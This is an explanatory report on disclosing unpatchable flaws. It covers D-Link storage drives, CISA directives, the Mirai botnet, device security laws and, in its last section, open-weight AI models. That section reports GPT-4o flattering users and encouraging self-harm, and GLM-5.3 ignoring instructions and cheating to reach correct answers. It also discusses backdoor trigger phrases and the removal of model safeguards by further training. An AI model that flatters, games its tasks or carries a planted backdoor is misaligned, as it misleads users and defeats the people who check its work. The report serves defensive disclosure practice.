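| TETRA | 2023 | 3 | Revised standard and some patches | Researchers' private notice |
| Railway brake link | 2018 | 8 | New protocol chosen | Unclear; possibly renewal, with pressure from CISA |

Demonstrations worked best when a company could respond alone, for instance by installing a filter, and did much less to make a whole industry buy new equipment. Nohl's tables were a vivid demonstration, but operators will probably retire more A5/1 equipment to reuse its frequencies than they did because of the tables. Browser makers can set a deadline for weak certificates because a few companies decide what nearly everyone's browser accepts. No telephone company has that power over the others, although a regulator can have it within one country.

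Users can sometimes add protection on top of the old protocol without waiting for its replacement. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, and a call made through it stays private even if the network underneath uses A5/1. The app cannot stop SS7 from revealing where the phone is, because the network cannot deliver anything without that information. Railways cannot add protection to the brake link in this way, because the devices at both ends of the train would have to support it, which would mean upgrading the same 70,000 devices.

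## Getting unsupported equipment and software out of use

American railways have chosen a new brake protocol, and they know who has to install it. An old storage drive in a dentist's office is harder to get out of use, because its maker may have refused to patch it and probably has no list of owners. The finder and the maker can only publish a notice telling people to stop using the product and hope that the owners see it.

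### D-Link's storage drives in 2024

The D-Link flaw CVE-2024-3273 affected drives used to share files over a network. GreyNoise (2024), a company that monitors attacks on the internet, explains that the drives' software had a built-in account with an empty password, meant only for the drives' own programs. The login code checked that the account existed and that the password was correct, but not whether anyone should be able to log in with it. An attacker could log in and run any command with a single web request.

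A researcher known as netsecfish found the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2024 | D-Link receives the report, and netsecfish posts about the flaw |
| April 4 | D-Link tells owners to stop using the drives |
| April 7 | GreyNoise sees the first attack |
| April 11 | CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws |
| May 2 | CISA's deadline for removing the drives |
| November 8 | D-Link refuses to patch another flaw in its old drives |
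| November 12 | Attacks on the second flaw begin |

The March dates come from TechTarget's *Flaws in legacy D-Link NAS devices under attack* (2024). SC Media reports that netsecfish also published a working exploit. The first attacker GreyNoise saw was trying to install the kind of malware that adds a device to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Two and a half years later, on November 2, 2026, decoy devices run by the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation recorded two attempted attacks, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2024).

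The number of drives at risk is much less clear. From a search on March 26, netsecfish estimated that more than 92,000 were reachable from the internet. GreyNoise lowered its figure to about 5,500 on April 9. Two days later, Censys' *D-Link NAS devices passwordless backdoor vulnerability CVE-2024-3273* (2024) put the number at about 4,100. Censys, which sells scanning services, thought the higher counts probably included devices that nobody had properly identified. A finder should have someone check such a figure before publishing it, because an inflated count draws attackers' attention to the flaw.

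Kovacs reports in *Unpatched Flaw in Legacy D-Link NAS Devices Exploited Days After Disclosure* that netsecfish estimated 61,000 drives were exposed to the second flaw, while Shadowserver saw about 1,100. Both figures are lower than the corresponding ones from the spring, so owners may have been retiring their drives, but the flaw and one of the scanners were different. A drive also disappears from these counts if its owner keeps using it but disconnects it from the internet, which is a good result too. The counts cannot show whether any drop was due to D-Link's notice, the attacks or ordinary breakdowns.

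### What a removal notice has to tell owners

D-Link's experience suggests five things to include.

1. The exact models. D-Link first named four. The number grew fivefold overnight, according to the online retailer Galaxus, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in D-Link Products* names 20. Someone with a DNS-320 who checked the first list would have found only the DNS-320L and might have kept using the drive. A few weeks of private notice would have given D-Link time to finish the list.

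2. How to recognize them. The DNS-320, DNS-320L and DNS-320LW are three different products. A photograph of the label, with an arrow pointing to the model number, would help more owners than a technical description of the flaw.

3. Whether any update removes the flaw. D-Link told customers who kept their drives to install the last firmware it had released. That is sensible, since it may repair older flaws, but it does not repair this one. D-Link also lists the notice in its index of security announcements with a "Yes" under "Resolved". The company may mean that it has finished with the matter, but an owner could easily take it to mean that a patch exists.

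4. What to do today. GreyNoise advised owners to check a router feature called UPnP, which lets devices inside a network open themselves to the internet. Turning it off costs nothing, though owners should also remove any opening they made by hand.

5. When to finish. It helps to give one date for disconnecting the device from the internet, which should be immediately, and a later one for replacing it. CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to remove the D-Link drives. A small firm may need longer, but a date is harder to put off than advice to replace the drive at some point.

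A notice helps only if it reaches the owner. According to the security company Field Effect, D-Link had no way to warn people through the drives, which could not update themselves or display alerts. Internet providers and online shops might be able to warn owners instead. Shadowserver sends network operators free reports of vulnerable devices at their addresses, and an internet provider can match an address to a customer. Online shops presumably know who bought a drive from them, at least while they keep the records.

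### A removal deadline for US agencies

The US government now orders its civilian agencies to remove some equipment because support has ended, even if no one has found a flaw in it. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-02 on February 5, 2026. It covers "edge devices", which sit at the boundary of a network and are reachable from outside. ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* lists firewalls, routers, switches, load balancers and wireless access points among them. Attackers like these devices because they provide a way into the systems behind them.

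Agencies must immediately move devices to a supported version of their software if one exists, unless the update would harm a critical function. The other deadlines, as Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) describes them, fall on these dates:

| Time allowed | Date | What agencies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 5, 2026 | Make an inventory of unsupported edge devices |
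| 12 months | February 5, 2027 | Remove devices on CISA's list whose support has ended by then |
| 18 months | August 5, 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months | February 5, 2028 | Have a process for continually finding such devices |

This spares finders some of the hardest decisions in disclosure. If an agency removes a router soon after support ends, a flaw found in that model two years later can't hurt the agency. The agency can also plan the purchase, since makers usually announce the end of support in advance. However, 18 months is a long time to leave a device in place if attackers are already using a flaw in it. CISA has other powers for emergencies. In a 2025 directive about attacks on Cisco firewalls, it told agencies to disconnect the unsupported ones at once.

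BOD 26-02 binds only federal civilian agencies, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that it also covers their contracts for managed network equipment and hosted services. Hospitals, towns, waterworks and private companies do not have to follow it. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, strongly encourages everyone else to take the same steps. But CISA has not published the list of devices and support dates it made for federal agencies. Publishing it would save a town's only computer technician a lot of searching and would tell attackers little, since most manufacturers publish these dates themselves.

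Storage drives like D-Link's are not among the types of device that ThaiCERT lists, even though thousands of them were reachable from the internet.

### A repair deadline that assumes a repair

Four months later, CISA issued another directive, BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing individual flaws. CISA linked it partly to AI's effect on the number of flaws found, according to Inside Privacy. An agency must check whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also look for signs of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies can leave low-risk flaws for longer, in some cases until the system's next major upgrade.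 Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt these deadlines.

The law firm Wiley Rein reads the directive as not addressing flaws that have no patch. According to its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists, and CISA treats patching as the normal remedy.

The D-Link flaw shows why the gap matters. In 2024, CISA judged that attackers were exploiting it, could automate the attack and would gain total control. An agency with one of these drives on the public internet would answer yes to all four questions but have no patch to install. It could still disconnect the drive within three days. CISA would probably accept disconnection, since its catalog already gives "retired and replaced" as the required action for this flaw. It could confirm this by adding a sentence to its guidance saying that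 disconnection meets the deadline when no patch exists.

### Open-source software that nobody maintains

Volunteers write much of the world's open-source software, and they sometimes lose interest, change jobs or die. Other people's products may keep using the code for years, as happened with Apache Axis 1. The volunteers may never have announced an end-of-support date, so a finder may learn that a project is abandoned only when nobody answers the vulnerability report.

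AI has greatly increased the number of reports waiting for an answer. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites the company's count of 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects as of May 22, 2026. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 flaws, about 12% of those it had reported.

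That leaves 1,452 reports, or 29% of the total, without a response, but not all of them necessarily went to abandoned projects. Some reports were recent, and many maintainers are overworked. Anthropic sent 3,225 of all the reports without an outside firm's check, so some may be mistaken. However, Anthropic looks mainly at widely used software, which is more likely than most to have an active maintainer. The share without a maintainer could well be higher among obscure components.

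AI companies have different rules for when a maintainer doesn't respond to a vulnerability report. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to pass the report to an outside coordinator if it hears nothing for 15 days. It will then publish when its new 30- or 45-day deadline expires. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish, or tell CISA and similar bodies, if a maintainer is unreachable or unresponsive, or if contact seems futile.

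OpenAI's flexibility lets it warn users of a plainly dead project immediately, but also lets it leave a report undisclosed indefinitely. Anthropic's 90-day deadline is clearer, provided the company keeps to it. Earlier in 2026, the security company VulnCheck wondered whether it would. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The Atlantic Council had also complained that Anthropic had revealed details of only 27 of 1,611 entries after two months, but most of the 90-day periods had presumably not ended by then.

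An extra month helps an abandoned project only if somebody uses it to look for other people who can act. Anthropic's free scanning service cannot help here because it serves only projects whose maintainers sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A coordinator could instead search for products that contain the code and warn their makers privately. Fifteen to thirty days leaves little time for this, so the search should start as soon as the project appears abandoned.

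The public notice should then tell developers which versions to remove and what they can use instead. Anthropic already tries to include a suggested patch with its reports. For an abandoned project, it could publish the patch with the notice, so that companies could repair their own copies while they look for a replacement. Sites where developers download components could also display a warning. The JavaScript registry npm has such a feature, but the component's owner normally has to turn it on, and in these cases the owner is gone.

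### Keeping the device but limiting who can reach it

Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, recommends isolating equipment that cannot be replaced soon and filtering the traffic that reaches it. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells firewalls and other products for this purpose, but the argument does not depend on buying from Cisco.

Isolation works well for machines with predictable network traffic. A hospital scanner may need to exchange data with only two or three other computers, so the hospital can put it on a separate part of the network and block all other traffic. An attacker who takes over a receptionist's computer then cannot reach the scanner directly. An office storage drive is harder to isolate fully because everyone in the office uses it, but the owner can still block access from outside.

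A filter inspects the remaining traffic and discards known attacks. For the first D-Link flaw, it could reject any login with the built-in account, which no owner needs to use. That rule would not have stopped attacks on the flaw that netsecfish disclosed in November, which required no login. Blocking access from the internet in April would have protected a drive from outside attacks on both flaws. Isolation is therefore the better first step, and filtering is mainly useful for connections that the owner cannot cut.

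Isolating an unsupported device does not last without attention. Lee warns that networks with no outside connection tend to get one, because a contractor needs to transfer data or an engineer wants to work remotely, and the temporary link stays in place. An owner who isolates a device still needs a date for replacing it, and someone has to check the network until then.

### Who pays, and who is left exposed

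A removal notice shifts the cost of a flaw from the maker to the owner. D-Link's customers had to buy new drives because the company did not write a patch. D-Link told SC Media that all of its consumer storage products were past the end of support, so customers could not get a supported replacement from the same company. According to TechRadar's *D-Link says it won’t fix a serious security flaw*, most of the drives in the November case seemed to belong to small and medium-sized businesses, which may have no technician and no budget to replace equipment that still works.

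Replacement also turns working equipment into waste. Owners can reduce this waste by replacing only the faulty part. The hard disks in a network drive can often go into a new enclosure, though the owner should copy the files first because the new device may erase them. A drive that nobody needs to reach over a network can still store backups if the owner connects it directly to one computer and leaves both offline.

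Lee notes that medical and industrial systems are often certified for only one set of software, which is hard to change. Throwing out a scanner because its computer is vulnerable could harm more patients than an attack would, particularly if it is the hospital's only one. For such equipment, the notice should recommend isolation first and replacement at the next planned purchase.

A notice also alerts attackers to owners who cannot act. This is a serious objection, because the first known attack came three days after D-Link's notice. But netsecfish had also published a working exploit, which made the attackers' work easier, though perhaps not by much because the attack was simple. Owners needed only the model number and the instruction to disconnect, so they would have lost nothing if netsecfish had withheld the exploit.

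The people least able to replace their equipment need help more than they need its vulnerabilities kept secret. A government that orders its own agencies to remove old routers could also pay for a small clinic to replace its router, or send someone to disconnect the old one from the internet.

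## From the Mirai botnet to device security law

The owner of a vulnerable storage drive has some reason to replace it, because an attacker could delete the files on it. Owners had less reason to act in 2016, when malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, because the devices usually kept working while Mirai used them to attack other people. California, Britain and the European Union have since passed laws that put duties on the companies that make and sell such products.

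### How Mirai spread

Mirai got into devices by guessing their factory passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe the process:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for controlling a computer with typed commands.
2. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins, picked at random from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords.
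3. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and login to a server that the attackers controlled.
4. Another server logged in and installed a copy of Mirai suited to the device's processor.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down rival malware and began searching for more devices.

If a device's login was on the list, ten guesses would find it only about one time in six, but other infected devices would soon try the same address.

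Mirai began spreading on August 1, 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. The total settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. On one day in September, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections.

Most of the devices the team could identify were cameras, video recorders and home routers. It could identify fewer than a third of the responses it collected from infected addresses, so the true mix may have been different.

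### Passwords that owners could not change

Changing the factory password would have protected some devices, but many with parts from the Chinese company Xiongmai would have stayed vulnerable. Their owners could set a new password on the settings page, but Telnet used a separate password written into the firmware, which the settings page could not change. A researcher at the security company Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a news site that Mirai had attacked, that users could not feasibly change the Telnet password. On October 6, Flashpoint found more than 515,000 vulnerable devices online.

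Xiongmai said it had turned Telnet off in newer firmware, though its statements gave two different dates for the change, April and September 2015. Older devices that could run the newer firmware could in principle be patched, but an owner would have had to learn that the device contained Xiongmai parts, find the right file and install it.

Few owners had a reason to go to that trouble. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most infected devices used less than 250 bytes a second while searching for others, too little to slow down a streaming film. An attack used more, but its victims were usually strangers. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who could prevent it. Hotels with Onity locks had more reason to act because their guests might complain.

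### The attack on Dyn and the copies of Mirai

On September 30, 2016, Mirai's author released its source code. Three weeks later, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the numerical addresses of websites. Many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit for parts of the day. Dyn may not have been the main target, because Antonakakis and colleagues noticed that the same attackers were targeting PlayStation and other gaming services, some of which relied on Dyn.

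Dyn first reported seeing tens of millions of addresses in the attack. That cannot be the number of infected devices, since Mirai never had more than about 600,000. Of 107,464 attacking addresses, 71% matched addresses that researchers had seen searching for victims in Mirai's distinctive way, so other malware may have taken part too.

The attack on Dyn came from a different set of control servers than the first big attacks in September. The team found 33 separate sets, although it could not prove that each had a different operator. Some operators attacked one another's servers. They also added new passwords, and in November one version began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers. This caused the peak of 600,000 infections and an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which patched its customers' routers quickly because it could update them automatically.

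Releasing Mirai's code seems to have done far more harm than releasing Project Basecamp's tools for industrial controllers. Researchers recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks in five months. Attackers using Mirai didn't need to know how a particular factory worked, and they could make money because people pay to knock rivals' game servers offline. Anyone publishing attack code should consider who would gain from using it, as well as how much skill it takes.

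### The recall that apparently never happened

On October 24, 2016, Xiongmai promised a recall and threatened to sue its critics. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported that the recall covered millions of devices, mainly cameras. Dark Reading's *Chinese Firm Defends Webcam Security After DDoS Attacks* (2016) mentioned only thousands, sold in the United States before April 2015. Xiongmai also blamed customers for not changing the default password, but this does not address Flashpoint's point about the password customers could not change.

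Two years later, Zach Wikholm of Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that Xiongmai appeared never to have carried out the recall. By then, the Austrian company SEC Consult had found that Xiongmai's devices came with a blank administrator password and accepted firmware without checking for a signature. SEC Consult searched 2% of the possible device numbers on Xiongmai's online service and estimated that about nine million devices were connected.

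Wikholm said Flashpoint had held back further findings because Xiongmai would not fix the flaws and publication would only make attacks easier. SEC Consult published its findings after giving Xiongmai seven months' notice, and advised people to stop using the devices.

SEC Consult published that advice with a list of more than 100 brands. Without the list, the advice would have been of little use, because Xiongmai's name rarely appears on the box. The list and the signs for recognizing a device were the most useful parts for owners, and neither would have taught an attacker how to install altered firmware. Flashpoint could have published similar guidance and kept its technical findings private.

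### Quarantining infected customers

Unlike Xiongmai, an internet provider can send a warning to the right household. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works with a European provider that has several million customers. They randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
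|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning during the 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 web domains, including online banking and sites with security tools. Any other page led to a notice with information about the infection and instructions. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option if they were quarantined repeatedly. The team counted a customer as clean only if its sensors also detected no sign of Mirai for another 21 days.

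Quarantine worked better than no warning by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Email had no measurable effect. Because the groups were small, the 18-point gap amounts to only about seven households, and the true effect of quarantine could be considerably larger or smaller.

This is partly because people missed the emails. Of 16 interviewed customers who received only an email, eight remembered getting it and six remembered reading it. All 18 interviewed customers from the quarantine group had read their notice. But quarantine also cut off their internet connection, which gave them a strong reason to act. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from reading the notice and how much from losing the connection.

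Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off removed it. Three-quarters of the customers whom the provider did not warn still got rid of it. In an earlier study of quarantine, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that roughly 85% of Mirai infections disappeared within two weeks. That study had no comparison group, and the experiment suggests that most of those infections would have disappeared without quarantine.

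Restarting a device does not change its password or close Telnet. The team infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online. Mirai reinfected six of them, after an average of two to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh imposed a 30-minute lockout on anyone who entered a wrong password, which kept Mirai out for the two days of the test.

Real customers did much better than the laboratory devices. Of 97 customers the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only five showed signs of Mirai again during the next five months. About 40% of all quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, and resetting a router can also close the opening that Mirai used. But customers who received no warning were rarely reinfected either, and the team could not explain why.

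Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of those quarantined ran a virus scanner on their computer, which could not have cleaned a camera, but nearly all were clean within two weeks. The provider could not tell which device was infected, so its advice had to be general. An instruction to unplug the camera would be easier to follow.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called its help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home could not work. The provider pays for those calls while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, so, like the camera's owner, it has little incentive to act. The provider also acts only after an infection. To protect people before an attack, it would have to look for vulnerable devices and cut off customers whose devices had not yet harmed anybody.

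### What the three laws require

California passed SB-327 in 2018. Britain's product security rules came into force in April 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, is taking effect in stages.

| | California's SB-327 | Britain's product security regime | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2020 | April 29, 2024 | Reporting: September 11, 2026; main duties: December 11, 2027 |
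| Passwords | Different on each device, or the owner must set a new login before first use | Different on each device, or chosen by the owner | No specific rule, but requires secure default settings and access controls |
| Contact for reporting flaws | No rule | Maker must publish one and say when it will respond | Maker must publish one and have a disclosure policy |
| Support period | No rule | Maker must publish it, but can choose the length | At least five years, unless people will use the product for less |
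| Products already sold | Not covered | Not covered | Reporting duty only, unless someone substantially modifies the product after the main duties begin |

California requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, its maker can meet this requirement by following the password rule. Since a 2022 amendment, makers can also meet it through security labels that follow federal criteria. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so the owner of a website that Mirai knocked offline could not use it to sue a camera maker.

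The British rules cover consumer products. They also forbid easily guessed passwords, such as ones that count upward from one device to the next. The government can order a company to recall products that break the rules, whereas Xiongmai's recall was voluntary. Later amendments exempted road vehicles and accepted certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels as proof of compliance.

California's law does not count a company as the manufacturer if it only buys a finished camera and puts its name on it. British and EU laws do, so each brand that SEC Consult listed would have to meet the rules itself. This gives regulators someone closer than a factory in China to pursue. A seller that exists only as a listing on a shopping site may still be hard to find, and about half of the brands on the list had no website.

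The EU's legal database marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed, but the current version has the same date as the original publication, which suggests a correction rather than new duties. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies report under several EU laws in one place. It was still going through the legislative process in September 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *CRA reporting obligations*.

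### Reporting flaws in products that are no longer supported

The EU's reporting duty matters most for unpatchable flaws, because it covers products that makers sold years ago and no longer support. When a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. A maker that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

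The maker does not have to repair a product whose support period has ended. Addleshaw Goddard, citing the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, says the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for that period. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the duty as lasting throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle", which might lead an owner to expect patches for as long as the device works.

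*Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that a maker must send the final report no later than 14 days after a patch or mitigation becomes available. If neither becomes available, as can happen with an unpatchable flaw, the deadline never arrives. The Commission could prevent this by confirming that advice to disconnect or replace the product counts as a mitigation.

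Makers also have some room to avoid reporting. The duty applies only when there is "reliable evidence" of an attack, and Ruohonen and Timmers warn that makers may report too little if they alone decide what is reliable. Makers do not have to search their old products for signs of attack. A finder who has such evidence should therefore send it to the maker in writing, so that the maker cannot easily claim later that it did not know.

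### Whether Mirai caused these laws

Official records link Mirai to device security law most clearly in Britain. When the government announced that its rules had come into force, it mentioned the 2016 Mirai attack, which it said had compromised 300,000 products. An official explanation written eight years later can overstate the attack's influence, but the ban on shared default passwords plainly addresses Mirai's method.

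The timing of California's law is consistent with Mirai having prompted it. Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced SB-327 in February 2017, less than four months after the attack on Dyn. But legislators were also worried about toys and appliances that spied on their owners. An early version of the bill would also have required devices to signal when they were collecting information, which would have done nothing against Mirai.

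The link to Mirai is weakest for the Cyber Resilience Act. When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, the explanatory memorandum cited other attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2021 attack through the software company Kaseya. KrebsOnSecurity had reported on European plans for device security rules in October 2016, before that month's attack on Dyn. Mirai's first large attacks had happened by then and may have added to the pressure for rules, but the Act covers far more than cameras with weak passwords.

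### Botnets since 2016

Botnets have grown more powerful since these laws began to appear. Mirai's attack on KrebsOnSecurity in September 2016 reached 623 billion bits a second. In late 2025, Cloudflare recorded an attack about 50 times as large, at 31.4 trillion bits a second, and linked it to the related botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf. By January 2026, Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap Android television boxes. American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the servers behind both botnets in March 2026 but, as with restarting a camera, this did not repair the devices.

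Better passwords alone would not have stopped these botnets. Aisuru's operators exploited software flaws and broke into a router maker's update server. Many of the television boxes had a developer service that let anyone connect without a password, so a rule requiring unique passwords might not have covered it. The EU's requirement for secure default settings should cover such a service, but only in products sold from December 2027.

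No published study seems to show that any of the three laws has reduced infections. Botnet growth does not show that the laws failed either, since attackers can use older devices and those sold in countries without such laws. A fair test would compare similar devices sold just before and just after a law took effect. Researchers who scan the internet can sometimes identify a camera's model, but they can rarely tell when or where somebody bought it. Makers could help by recording the manufacturing date in the firmware where a scanner can read it.

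## Applying the lessons to released AI model weights

Unlike an insecure camera, which eventually breaks and is thrown away, a published AI model does not wear out, and anyone who has a copy can make another. A developer publishes a model by releasing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Other people can then run and alter this open-weight model on their own computers. If someone later finds a flaw, the developer cannot correct other people's copies.

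### Why nobody can recall a released model

OpenAI has offered some models as a service and released others as files. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's servers. Outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to install anything.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same problem, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have removed the old one from anyone's computer. Some users would also have had a reason to keep the old version,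 because a company that has adapted a model to its own work has to repeat the adaptation and testing whenever it switches.

The operator of a service can also screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai described three protections for its new model, GLM-5.3, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). One system screened risky requests, another monitored the model's work, and Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The training changed the weights themselves, but the two systems are separate from the weights and work only where somebody chooses to run them.

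### Errors, planted behavior and removable safeguards

Some flaws harm the people who use the model. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also cheated to reach correct answers, according to the headline of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A company that learns of these flaws can check the model's work more carefully, limit which files it may change, or use another model. Publishing such flaws does little to help attackers, and users have a reason to act on the warning.

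Hidden behavior that someone planted in training, often called a backdoor, is more dangerous to publish. A model might write sound code but add a security hole when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several developers in different countries, any of whom could add something harmful. Users are the likely victims, so they need a warning. But if the finder publishes the phrase, attackers can try it on every product built on the model. The finder should first privately tell the companies with the most users, which can block the phrase while they look for a replacement model. Blocking it is a stopgap, because the model may also respond to other phrases that nobody has found.

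Disclosure works differently when the flaw is a safeguard that people can remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Casper and colleagues, someone who has the weights can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, and developers can only hope to make this laborious. Warning everyone who has the model protects nobody, because the person with the copy may be the attacker. Casper and colleagues also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The children harmed by this never had a copy of the model, just as most of Mirai's victims never owned one of the hijacked cameras.

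Defenders therefore learn little from a report that someone has removed a particular model's safeguards, because they should already have assumed this. Measuring what the model can do without its safeguards is more useful, and a researcher can publish that result without explaining how to remove them.

### Who can still act

Hosting sites can stop distributing a model. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that thousands of other models without their original safeguards had been on the site that summer and that many remained, including some with similar advertising. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently. Its rules ban models designed for breaking into computers, but the removal of a model's safeguards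 does not prove that it was designed for that purpose.

Removing a model also leaves every downloaded copy in place. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but that offering altered models to everybody was a different matter. Publishing a working exploit likewise differs from leaving determined attackers to develop their own.

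Cloud providers have some control because the strongest models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. That is far more than the memory of a home graphics card, so many people will rent computers to run it. A cloud company that runs the model for its customers can screen their requests. If it only rents out the machines, it may learn of an attack only when a victim complains. Cloud providers have no control over small models that people run on their own laptops.

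Companies that build products on a model can restrict what it does in those products, and the original developer can change the next version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that on October 24, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Less than three weeks later, someone was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. A model that refuses nothing may still lack the skill to carry out an attack, so the advertisement does not show that Moonshot's change failed. Testers could find out whether it did by comparing the unrestricted version with the earlier Kimi K3.

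Organizations that attackers are likely to target can patch their software, isolate old equipment and prepare for more frequent attacks without anybody's cooperation. When the safeguards on a capable model can be removed, these organizations are the most important ones to warn, although they may never have heard of the model.

### Getting a report to all of them

No single list covers everyone who needs to know about a flaw in an open-weight model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Many researchers who find AI flaws did not know some of these systems existed. The team saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might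 have the same flaw.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built a single form to replace the repeated paperwork. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form lists the authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person has to complete only six fields and can send the same report to dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. The form covers any kind of flaw, not just security holes. This broad scope draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and other colleagues.

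*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that send out reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports labeled with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and so could a company that had built a product on it. If each company records which model it started from, this would avoid the problem with Apache Axis 1, where companies may have forgotten that they had copied the code. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules.

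Longpre and colleagues tried out prototypes of FLARE-AI with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organizations, and none of the seven AI developers among them was Chinese, although Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. They also postponed the question of how to handle flaws that spread when other people adapt a model, which is a central problem for open weights.

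A vulnerability report could also usefully include a hash of the weights file, so that recipients can check whether they have exactly the same version. An altered copy would have a different hash even if it had the same flaw, so the report would still need to name the original model.

### Testing before release

Nobody can undo a release, so the developer's most important decision comes before it. The safeguards team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers two techniques among the most important: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and giving testers full access to audit the model before the developer decides whether to publish it.

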